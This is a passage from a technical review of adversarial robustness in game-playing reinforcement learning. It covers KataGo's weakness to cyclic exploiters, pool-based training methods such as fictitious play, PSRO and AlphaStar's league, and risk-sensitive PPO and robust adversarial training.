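| After nine rounds | fresh, bamboo joints | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | fresh, opening passes | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 9% |

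The nine rounds of training gave the network almost no protection when it searched little. After 500 GPU-days, the bamboo-joint exploiter was winning over 60% of games against the network at 256 positions per move, sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat the undefended network. When the network searched more, the exploiter's progress stalled. It might have started winning with further training, as the original exploiter did after a long stretch with almost no wins, and Tseng and colleagues do not claim that the final network is safe at that level of search.

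Search helps most when a mistake has consequences within a few moves. In the gift attack, they appear within two or three moves, so a program that looks a little further ahead sees the problem. In a cyclic attack, the last chance to save the ring can come many moves before the capture. An exploiter can widen that gap by giving its surrounding groups more liberties, so the target has to look further ahead. Against the strongest cyclic exploiters, the defended programs needed a larger increase in search than they needed to beat copies of themselves, so they fell short of the baseline for inference-compute robustness.

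Searching more than their targets was not the only reason the exploiters won. The gift exploiter and the two fresh ones examined 600 positions per move, while their targets examined 512. With no search, these exploiters still won between 13% and 29% of games.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original exploit, also learned several of the new attacks. The gift attack worked when KataGo searched one position per move but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. The bigger-ring attack beat the December 2023 network on the third attempt, at 4,096 positions per move. The version tuned to that network took more than 20 attempts at 512 positions, and Pelrine succeeded by making the final threat look like an ordinary, valuable capture. A cyclic attack on the transformer worked at 65,536 positions and was the easiest to carry out. None of the defended programs was human-robust, because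 they lost through mistakes an amateur could have avoided.

A PPO agent that picks moves straight from its network does no search, so the relevant results are those with little or no search. With a search of four positions per move, every network that Tseng and colleagues tested remained vulnerable to some exploiter. Gleave and colleagues trained a simulated runner, which used no search, against one exploiter, and it still lost to a new one.

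### KataGo since 2025

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed a good deal since. According to its update log, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them on 25 August. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, whereas Tseng and colleagues' transformer had been weaker than a convolutional network for the same amount of computation. By November 2026, a transformer was the strongest network in KataGo's ratings.

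The log contains no tests of these networks against cyclic attacks. The ratings don't measure resistance to such attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which is designed to build a ring. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that the new architecture alone removes the weakness. But the new networks are stronger than theirs and belong to a training run that has used cyclic positions since 2022, so the 78% loss rate from 2024 is not an estimate of how often the new networks would lose to these attacks.

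## Does training against a pool of varied opponents help?

Training against a pool of opponents makes an agent less likely to forget old skills, and in some games it makes the agent much stronger. It has done far less to protect agents from new exploiters. In Street Fighter II, exploiters won at least 88% of games, no matter which of the tested kinds of pool the agent had trained against. The clearest gains in robustness come from two very small games.

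### Saving old checkpoints

The simplest pool consists of *checkpoints*, frozen copies of the agent saved during training. When two simulated ants raced to opposite goals and each trained against the other's latest version, one became more skilled early in training and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a random older version of the opponent in each game, which made training steadier.

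Bansal and colleagues then tested how old the sampled opponents should be. If the latest version is number $v$, the program samples the opponent uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives only the latest version, and $\delta = 0$ gives the whole history. They trained sumo wrestlers with four values of $\delta$ and matched the agents against one another at many points in training. Some games ended in draws.

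| $\delta$ | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (latest only) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| 0.0 (whole history) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the lowest win rate for both ants and humanoids. Training against versions from the whole history worked best for ants but poorly for humanoids. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so training against it is of little use, whereas an untrained ant is still a decent opponent in a small ring.

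This kind of pool did not protect the simulated runner that Gleave and colleagues attacked, which had trained with one.

### Fictitious play and NFSP

A method from 1951 called *fictitious play* gives a theoretical reason to expect more from a pool. It repeats three steps:

1. Average all the policies in the pool.
2. Find the best response to that average.
3. Add the best response to the pool.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if each new policy is a best response to the average of the pool, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the pool starts with the 50/30/20 rock-paper-scissors agent, whose exploitability is 0.3. The first best response is paper, and the next two are both scissors. The average's exploitability falls to 0.13 with ten policies in the pool and to 0.048 with a hundred. The guarantee applies only to the average, and each added policy, which always plays a single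 action, is as exploitable as possible on its own.

*Fictitious self-play* uses reinforcement learning instead of computing an exact best response. In the recent versions that Zhang and colleagues describe, the learner draws its opponents uniformly from all its earlier policies. When the learner uses PPO, this is close to sampling checkpoints from the whole training run.

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, train a second network to represent the average, which a designer can then deploy. Their method, *neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP), works as follows:

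1. Before each game, the agent chooses which network to play with. It uses the best-response network 10% of the time and the average network otherwise.
2. It stores what happened in a memory of recent play. If it used the best-response network, it also stores its own choices in a second memory.
3. It trains the best-response network on the first memory, to estimate the value of each action.
4. It trains the average network to imitate the choices in the second memory.

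The second memory has limited space, so it keeps a random sample of the agent's best-response choices from the whole of training. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent choices instead, the method diverged.

In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) reached an exploitability of 0.06, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. But NFSP can be slow. In Matching Pennies, it took more than 3,000 iterations to converge, while ordinary fictitious play took 200, according to *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019). NFSP also doesn't train PPO against a pool of opponents, because its best-response network learns action values from stored games. In Rudolph and colleagues' benchmark of small games, PPO-style methods without a pool were less exploitable than NFSP.

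### Prioritised sampling

Uniform sampling spends as much time on opponents the agent already beats as on those it struggles with. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* draws the difficult ones more often. If $x_j$ is the agent's win rate against pool member $j$, one common rule draws that member with probability

$$p_j = \frac{(1-x_j)^2}{\sum_k (1-x_k)^2}.$$

Take a pool of three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time:

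| Agent's win rate | Weight $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games | Share under uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 33% |

If the agent forgets how to beat an old opponent, its win rate against that opponent falls and the opponent returns to the training games. This works only if the program keeps its win-rate estimates up to date. If the agent's estimated win rate against an opponent is exactly 1, that opponent gets a weight of zero, so the program could never detect from the sampled games that the agent had started to lose to it.

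*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule for half of its training games and the latest opponent for the other half. Three simulated drones, the pursuers, try to catch a fourth, the evader, and the rule uses a score that also rewards a quick catch. Pursuers that trained only against the latest evader won 51% of games against an evader trained the same way. Pursuers trained with the prioritised pool won 93% against the same evader. They also did better against an evader that followed hand-written rules, winning 88% of games compared with 69%. These are large gains against unfamiliar opponents, but nobody had trained those evaders to exploit the pursuers.

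### Policy-space response oracles

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) uses game theory to decide how much each pool member matters. It keeps a pool for each side of the game and repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player picks a policy from its pool, and compute that game's Nash equilibrium.
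3. Train a new policy for one side as a best response to the other side's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the new policy to its pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with a pool containing only rock. The best response is paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response can beat that on average. PSRO has reached the exact equilibrium with three policies, while fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.048 with a hundred policies.

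A large game may require a huge number of policies, though, and each one takes a full training run. The equilibrium also covers only strategies already in the pool. When the pool contained only rock and paper, "always paper" looked safe because no policy in the pool played scissors.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, trained with the most elaborate pool. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a *league* of three kinds of agent. All of them start from a network that imitates human games and then learn with a policy-gradient method other than PPO.

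- **Main agents** are the ones the designers want to deploy. They play some games against current main agents and others against past members of the league, with more games against those that beat them.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- **League exploiters** play against past members of the whole league and look for weaknesses that many of them share.

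From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. The exploiters can then restart from the imitation network, which encourages them to find different weaknesses. The main agents later play the frozen exploiters and learn to beat them. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, except that the league keeps several attackers running all the time.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains that a league's main agent tries to beat every policy in the population, whereas PSRO trains against the subset of policies that its equilibrium selects.

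Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller runs, on one map and with one pairing of StarCraft's races. They rated each main agent against a separate set of test agents:

| Training opponents | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn uniformly | 1143 |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1273 |
| Current version only | 1519 |
| Half current version, half prioritised past versions | 1540 |
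| The same mixture plus main exploiters | 1693 |
| The same mixture plus both kinds of exploiter | 1824 |

Plain self-play produced a much stronger agent than training against either pool of past versions alone, but the agent forgot more. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46% over training, compared with about 70% for the three methods that used past versions. Mixing self-play with games against past versions kept the strength and reduced the forgetting. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating by another 284 points, equivalent to winning about 84% of games against the agent trained without them.

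In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents did better against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents became more robust. However, they had trained against many earlier exploiters of the same design, and an attacker with a different method or more time might do better. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their games against human players did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

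### New exploiters in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the most direct test of whether a pool protects against a new exploiter. They trained one agent, the protagonist, against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting parameters. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. After this training, they froze the protagonist and trained new exploiters against it. Every agent learned with PPO, and each protagonist trained for 25 million steps.

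In Laser Tag, two players move around a small grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Exploiters needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of an agent trained by plain self-play, and almost twice as many against an agent trained with a pool of 80 opponents. Larger pools generally helped more, but each increase in size helped less than the last, and the results varied a lot between runs.

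The protection also wore off, as exploiters that kept training for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the pool-trained agents on average. Exploiters trained against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end the self-play agents looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave attribute this decline to unstable exploiter training. A real attacker could save the best version of an exploiter, so the time until it first gets ahead is a more useful measure than its final performance.

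The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target, so the aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Attacks in this game failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other meaningless signals, which an ideal player would ignore. Exploiters could then use the signals to confuse an aggressor trained by self-play. An aggressor trained with two opponents did about as well against a new exploiter as the self-play aggressor did against its ordinary partner. Pools of 4, 8 and 16 gave no clear further benefit, probably because the game has few broad strategies.

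The defence requires much more training than the attack. With 80 opponents, the defender must train 81 policies for a total of about 2 billion steps. In Laser Tag, this forced the attacker to train for at most about 15 million more steps. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training can still be worthwhile, for example when a company limits how many games outsiders can play against its agent.

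### New exploiters in Street Fighter II

Li and colleagues tested fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league in a richer game, Street Fighter II. All three methods used PPO and started from a policy already trained against the game's hardest built-in computer player. For comparison, "independent PPO" trained two learners against each other's latest version. Li and colleagues then trained PPO exploiters against the highest-rated policy from each method. The table gives figures for policies on the left and right sides of the screen.

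| Training method | Training steps, millions (left/right) | Elo rating (left/right) | Exploiter's win rate (left/right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against the computer player only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

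PSRO and the league produced much stronger players than independent PPO, but their policies were about as easy to exploit as its policies. The league trained for roughly 14 times as many steps as independent PPO, yet exploiters won about 94% of games against both. Small differences between methods mean little because win rates typically varied by several percentage points across the three training seeds. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by blocking attacks and using well-timed low kicks.

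The test is not entirely fair to fictitious self-play and PSRO, because their guarantees apply to a mixture of policies and Li and colleagues tested single policies. A player that drew a new policy from the PSRO mixture before each game might have been harder to exploit. The PPO settings also had no entropy bonus, which may have made all the agents more predictable.

### Why Big 2 favoured the latest policy

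The card game Big 2 gave the opposite result to Bansal and colleagues' wrestling matches. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained PPO agents against different opponents for 320,000 games each. Each agent then played 1,000 games against three copies of each of three fixed programs. An average player would win 25% of these four-player games.

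| Training opponents | Wins against random play | Wins against a simple rule | Wins against the strongest rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Saved checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| The strongest rule-based program only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Patwa's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the agent has already learned to punish, so the agent learns little from playing them when training is short. This fits the results for the humanoid wrestlers, which gained nothing from opponents that couldn't stand, and the low ratings of AlphaStar's agents that played only past versions. Patwa adds that variety might help more in a longer run.

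The evidence against checkpoints is weak, though. Each row comes from a single training run, and a gap of 2.9 percentage points over 1,000 games could easily be due to chance. The checkpoint agent may also have done worse partly because it had fewer decisions to learn from. PPO learned from all four players' decisions when the current policy played every seat, but it did not learn from the decisions of old checkpoints.

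The Big 2 result is also weak evidence about new exploiters, because the three test programs did not adapt to the agent. In Street Fighter II, the league had a large lead in rating but almost no advantage against exploiters. Likewise, an agent trained on checkpoints could score lower against fixed programs and be either harder or easier to exploit.

### One dangerous opponent among many

A large pool is not necessarily varied. Two hundred checkpoints from one training run may all share a blind spot, because each developed from earlier ones. Czempin and Gleave's opponents started from different random networks, and each trained specifically to beat the protagonist, so they were more like the exploiters in the final test. In Street Fighter II, every pool started from the same pretrained policy, which may be one reason those pools gave so little protection.

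Bansal and colleagues trained three wrestlers together, each drawing opponents from the others and from their past versions. For humanoids, the best of the three did significantly better than the best agent from three separate self-play runs. For ants, training together made little difference, and they suspect that ants fight in much the same way even when trained separately.

Even when the pool contains a dangerous opponent, the agent may not learn to handle it. In the strategy game described earlier, guarding against an early attack is worthwhile only if the attack comes in more than about 1.6% of games. If one member of the pool always attacks and the program samples opponents uniformly, guarding is worthwhile in a pool of 50, where the attacker appears in 2% of games, but not in a pool of 100, where it appears in 1%.

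Prioritised sampling helps only up to a point. Suppose the agent wins 50% of games against each of 99 ordinary opponents and 20% against the attacker. Under the squared rule, the attacker appears in 2.5% of games, so the agent starts to learn the defence, but the attacker appears less often as the agent improves. Once the agent wins about 36% of those games, the attacker's share has dropped to 1.6%, which is too small to make further improvement worthwhile. The agent would still lose 64% of its games to an opponent in its own pool. A main exploiter could keep pushing the main agent to improve, since it searches for the weakness for as long as the main agent has it.

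### The cost, and rewards for variety

Pool methods that rely on best responses must repeatedly train new policies. Each best response in Street Fighter II took 10 million steps. PSRO must also update its table of results, which has 400 pairings when each side has 20 policies. AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, which amounts to about 17,000 chip-days, and created almost 900 players. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) builds on this kind of league and aims to train its exploiters on less data.

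Smaller leagues can lose their variety. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league for one StarCraft II race, but processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units. The league had both kinds of exploiter and started from human games, so neither exploiters nor human games guarantee variety.

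To fix this, Han and colleagues divided the human games by strategy or type of unit and trained a separate imitation network on each group. New exploiters started from these specialised networks, and others continued from old exploiters that still had room to improve. The league then produced a much wider range of units and strategies. The final agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, but Han and colleagues also changed other parts of the training, so the result can't be credited to variety alone.

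Designers can also reward variety directly, by training each pool member to maximise

$$J(\pi) + \lambda\,D(\pi),$$

where $J$ is its average result, $D$ measures how much its play differs from the rest of the pool, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of being different. The hard part is choosing $D$. Suppose a pool contains only "always rock". A reward for playing different actions favours paper and scissors equally, although scissors loses to everything in the pool. That may be useful, because the equilibrium needs scissors. In a larger game, an agent can earn the same kind of reward by wandering about before it attacks, which gives the others nothing new to defend against.

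AlphaStar uses human play to avoid meaningless differences between agents. In some training games, an agent earns extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as a particular order of buildings. It is also penalized for straying too far from the imitation network. This prepares the main agents for styles that people use, but it helps less against a strategy that no human has tried. Jiang and colleagues instead give the agents in their population different attitudes to risk. Czempin and Gleave leave open whether a few opponents trained to be as different as possible could replace a large pool.

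## Can PPO be changed to treat the opponent's unknown actions as a risk?

A small change to PPO's advantage estimate can make an agent cautious or daring about what its opponent might do. A population of agents trained this way beat plain self-play agents in two games. But the cautious version only gives more weight to bad outcomes that occurred in training, so it offers little protection against a strategy that no training opponent used.

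### The opponent as a source of chance

If a learner treats its opponent as part of the environment, the opponent's choices are part of the environment's randomness. Ordinary PPO averages over that randomness, so it gives a certain payoff of 0.2 the same value as a gamble with an average payoff of 0.2.

Jiang and colleagues, who blame the narrow style of self-play agents on this focus on the average, propose *risk-sensitive PPO* (RPPO). It has a setting called the *risk level*, $\tau$, between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the surprise at one step, as in ordinary advantage estimation. Write $\delta^+$ for the surprise if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\delta^-$ for the surprise if it is negative and 0 otherwise. RPPO revises its value estimates with the *expectile Bellman operator*:

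$$\mathcal{T}_\tau V(s) = V(s) + \frac{1}{\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\tau\,\delta^+ + (1-\tau)\,\delta^-\right].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers both the agent's own choice of action and whatever follows. At $\tau = 0.5$, good and bad surprises count equally, which gives the ordinary average. Below 0.5, the operator leaves bad surprises unchanged and multiplies good ones by $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which is 3/7 at $\tau = 0.3$. Above 0.5, it shrinks the bad ones instead.

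Jiang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the operator converges to one set of values. These values rise with $\tau$, approaching the worst case as $\tau$ goes to 0 and the best case as $\tau$ goes to 1. For an agent that always takes a gamble yielding +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, the value is 0.2 when $\tau = 0.5$, −0.71 when $\tau = 0.1$, and −0.97 when $\tau = 0.01$.

The worst case in this proof covers the agent's own actions as well as events outside its control. Near $\tau = 0$, a situation therefore gets a very low value if the agent might blunder in it, even if a good move is available.

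### A safe action and a bold one

PPO needs an advantage for each action, so RPPO applies the same weights to the surprises that follow that action:

$$A_\tau(s,a) = \frac{1}{\max(\tau,\,1-\tau)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\tau\,\delta^+ + (1-\tau)\,\delta^-\right].$$

The clipped objective stays the same. Suppose a situation has a value of 0, and the agent can choose between a safe action that always yields 0.1 and a bold action that is the gamble above. At $\tau = 0.3$, the safe action's advantage is 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.04, and the bold action's advantage is (0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4) / 0.7, or about −0.14.

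| Risk level $\tau$ | Advantage of the safe action | Advantage of the bold action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.33 | safe |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | −0.14 | safe |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | bold |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.43 | bold |

The preference flips where $0.1\tau = 0.6\tau - 0.4(1-\tau)$, which gives $\tau \approx 0.44$.

The result depends on the 0.1 being certain. Suppose the safe action instead leads to a position that the agent wins 55% of the time, for the same average of 0.1. At $\tau = 0.3$, the learner values that position at about −0.31 and prefers the bold action again. If every action led straight to a win or a loss, the agent would prefer the action most likely to win at every risk level. The risk level can change the agent's choices only in games with draws, margins of victory or several uncertain steps.

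### Looking further ahead

Ordinary advantage estimation adds up the prediction errors along a game. RPPO can't do this, because it weights gains and losses differently, so they no longer cancel. Instead, it works backwards through the recorded game and applies those weights again at each step. It does this for many lengths of lookahead, up to about 50 steps, and averages the results, multiplying a result's weight in the average by $\lambda$ for each extra step.

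Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this adds bias whenever $\tau$ differs from 0.5. Suppose all the value estimates are 0 and the agent wins three steps later. At $\tau = 0.3$, the longest lookahead multiplies the win's value of 1 by 3/7 three times, which leaves about 0.08. A loss at the same distance keeps its full value of −1. The extra calculation also slows training. In a simulated wrestling game, 100 million steps of self-play took 10 hours with RPPO and 7 with PPO.

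### What different risk levels look like

Jiang and colleagues first tried RPPO in a world without an opponent. The agent has 25 steps to reach a flag on a 4×4 grid and loses a point for each step it spends in water. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the wind will push it in a random direction. Agents with $\tau$ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest route, away from the water. Those from 0.5 to 0.7 took a middle route, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 walked along the water's edge. The agent at 0.1 was so cautious that it didn't always reach the flag.

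The two competitive games were Slimevolley, a volleyball game in which each player has five lives, and Sumoants, a version of the sumo contest between four-legged robots. In Sumoants, a cautious agent ($\tau = 0.3$) spread its legs and kept low, while a daring one ($\tau = 0.7$) kept attacking. The scoring may encourage the cautious agent's defensive style, because an agent loses 1,000 points for a draw and 2,000 for a loss.

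Jiang and colleagues then trained nine agents for each game, each against its own past versions, with $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.9. In Sumoants, the more cautious agents generally won. In Slimevolley, no level of caution was best. The agent at 0.4 won 97% of its games against the agent at 0.2, but each roughly tied with the agent at 0.6. The more cautious agent, at 0.2, lost almost every game to an opponent from outside its own training, so caution does not guarantee safety.

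### A population with mixed attitudes to risk

Caution can also serve a different purpose, which is to make training opponents more varied. Jiang and colleagues' population method, RPBT, trains five agents with initial risk levels of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Each round has four steps:

1. Each agent plays opponents drawn uniformly from a pool of all five agents and their past versions.
2. Each agent updates its network with RPPO at its own risk level.
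3. An agent whose Elo rating has fallen too far behind copies the network and risk level of a stronger one.
4. The program shifts the copied risk level by a random amount of up to 0.2 in either direction.

The agents explored a wide range of risk levels early in training. Later the levels settled between 0.3 and 0.7 in Slimevolley and between 0.2 and 0.4 in Sumoants. At the end of training, the designer keeps the agent with the highest rating.

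Jiang and colleagues compared their method with seven others, all using PPO. One trained a population of five agents that differed only in their random seeds. Three others, MEP, TrajeDi and DvD, directly reward differences within the population, and another varies the size of rewards and penalties between agents. They trained each method three times, chose its highest-rated agent, and played the chosen agents against each other over 200 games.

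| Opponent's training method | RPBT's win rate in Slimevolley | RPBT's win rate in Sumoants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 64% | 67% |
| Population with different seeds only | 56% | 63% |
| MEP | 64% | 58% |
| TrajeDi | 59% | 63% |
| Varied rewards and penalties | 60% | 56% |
| PSRO | 53% | 53% |
| DvD | 48% | 54% |

Over 200 games, an agent could easily win up to about 57% by chance against an equally strong opponent. RPBT was therefore clearly stronger than plain self-play but not clearly stronger than PSRO or DvD, though a PSRO run took 34 hours and the other methods took about 12. Each comparison also involves only one agent per method, so it gives little evidence of how much the results would vary between training runs.

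The comparison with the seed-only population is the best test of whether mixed risk levels help, and their advantage is clearer in Sumoants. Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking, because DvD was one of the two strongest rivals even though its agents showed no sign of diversity when Jiang and colleagues plotted the situations that each population's members reached in play.

In Slimevolley, a version of RPBT that kept the five initial risk levels fixed won only 36% of games against the single agent trained at $\tau = 0.8$, whereas the full method, which adjusts them, won 96%. In Sumoants, adjusting the levels made no clear difference. RPBT won 73% of Sumoants games against the single agent at $\tau = 0.5$, but only 50% and 51% against those at 0.1 and 0.2. Caution may account for most of the gain in that game, since one cautious agent trained against its own history did as well as the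 best of a population of five.

### Caution can't supply a missing opponent

All of these opponents came from other training runs, so the matches test RPBT against unfamiliar play. But Jiang and colleagues did not freeze their agents and train new exploiters to beat them, as Czempin and Gleave did with their populations, so the win rates don't show whether RPBT is harder to exploit. The Elo rating used to select which risk levels survive also comes from games within the population, so selection favours levels that work against known opponents.

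There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues, 2024) describes a cautious expectile as the average an agent would get if an adversary could change the probabilities of the outcomes within fixed limits. The adversary can raise the odds of a bad outcome by a factor of at most $(1-\tau)/\tau$, which is 7/3 at $\tau = 0.3$, but it can't give any probability to an outcome that originally had none.

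In the strategy game, guarding against an early attack pays off only if the attack comes in more than about 1.6% of games. If the agent's copies attack in 0.1% of games, a learner with $\tau = 0.3$ acts as if they attacked in about 0.23%, so it still doesn't guard. For it to guard, the risk level would have to be below about 0.06, which is more extreme than the level that stopped an agent from reliably reaching the flag. RPPO applies its weights at every step, so a threat that builds up over several uncertain moves can gain more weight than this. If the attack never occurs in the training games, no risk level helps, because there are no bad surprises from it to reweight.

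Clavier and colleagues' experiments show both the value and the limits of caution. They trained simulated robots, then measured each robot's score under the worst of many changes to the simulated physics. TD3 is a standard single-agent algorithm, and M2TD3 is a version of it that trains under the altered conditions and aims to maximize its worst-case score.

| Training method | Worst score, half-cheetah robot | Worst score, walking robot |
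|---|---|---|
| TD3, normal conditions only | −340 | 680 |
| Cautious TD3, normal conditions only | −270 | 2,770 |
| M2TD3, altered conditions | 3,140 | 2,830 |
| Cautious TD3, randomly altered conditions | 2,860 | 3,410 |

Caution alone helped the walker a lot, perhaps because it already risked falling under normal conditions. But it barely helped the half-cheetah, which needed training under altered conditions. Clavier and colleagues conclude that M2TD3 generally did better than caution alone because its training included dangerous cases.

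### How caution can make an agent easier to exploit

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, study players who are averse to the uncertainty their opponents create. Such a player acts as if an imaginary adversary could shift the opponents' strategies, but only to strategies close to the ones they really play. The paper also shows that a zero-sum game can stop being zero-sum once the players are risk-averse. A player's equilibrium strategy then loses the usual guarantee of at least breaking even against any opponent.

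Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option, to concede, which pays the opponent 0.1 unless both players concede. The ordinary equilibrium never concedes. But at $\tau = 0.3$, a learner values an even gamble between +1, 0 and −1 at about −0.31, so it prefers a certain loss of 0.1. If both players always conceded, either could gain 0.1 by playing rock instead. Two such learners are in equilibrium when each concedes about 72% of the time and otherwise plays the three original actions equally. An unknown opponent who never concedes would win about 0.07 per round from either learner, but would only break even against the ordinary equilibrium.

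Mazumdar and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the players dislike only the randomness that others introduce. An equilibrium may not exist if they also dislike their own randomness. This could matter for RPPO because its value estimates mix the two sources. An agent may avoid a situation where the best policy is to bluff at random, because its own bluffing makes the result less predictable.

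### An adversary that searches for trouble

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train a second network, the adversary, to disturb a simulated robot by pushing on it, for example at its feet or torso. Training alternates between the robot's network and the adversary, holding one fixed while the other improves. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's.

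Pinto and colleagues have an aim close to that of risk-sensitive learning. They want to maximise the average result in the worst few percent of cases, a quantity called *conditional value at risk*. They use an adversary to produce bad cases instead of waiting for them to occur. The adversary's maximum force acts like the risk level, because a stronger adversary makes the robot prepare for worse cases. However, an adversary that is too strong makes learning unstable.

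For each task, they trained 50 robots with an adversary and 50 without, using a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. They then froze each robot and trained a new adversary against it. The robots that had trained with an adversary performed better under this attack. Jiang and colleagues' work lacks this kind of test, although the new adversaries could interfere only in the same limited ways as the old ones.

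An agent trained against a single adversary can fail against others. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, 2020) trained robots with PPO against one adversary, then tested them against adversaries from other training runs. The robots did well against their own adversary but very badly against the others. Robots trained against three adversaries still performed well in the same test.

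Vinitsky and colleagues explain this with the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. Several adversaries can teach it that a strong wind might come from either side. Under new physical conditions, a hopping robot averaged 472 points with plain PPO, 913 with one adversary and 1,598 with three. Five adversaries did no better than three, perhaps because each had less training.

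The adversary may also learn faster than the robot and make training unstable, as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, therefore reduce the adversary's incentive to attack when the robot is already close to falling. In their tests, stronger attacks at such moments made learning worse, because a robot that keeps falling learns little.

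Wu and colleagues also trained new adversaries against their frozen robots. Their method had the highest average score on all four tasks. On a running task, for example, it averaged 300, compared with 258 for Pinto and colleagues' method. But scores on that task typically varied by about 50 points between the five training runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

In a board game or a fighting game, the equivalent of these adversaries is an exploiter that can make any legal move. Training against exploiters can reveal strategies that never come up in self-play, which making the agent more cautious can't do. But KataGo has repeatedly lost to new attackers, which shows that such a search can miss many strategies.

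### Risk-averse learning in 2026

Most of the recent work uses risk aversion for other purposes. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) applies a policy-gradient method to the expectile of an agent's total result, but in a setting without an opponent. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) includes a game of tag in which two learners chase a runner whose policy never changes. Risk aversion made the training runs more consistent, with similar final performance, but the experiment doesn't test the chasers against unfamiliar play because the runner's policy is fixed.

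*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses risk-averse self-play to train language models. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. The model gives extra weight to rival answers that would beat its own. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, a single model playing itself is still enough to find the equilibrium of this modified game. In their experiments, risk aversion improved safety results without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate. The rival answers still come from a known distribution, so this method also fails to account for answers that no rival produces.

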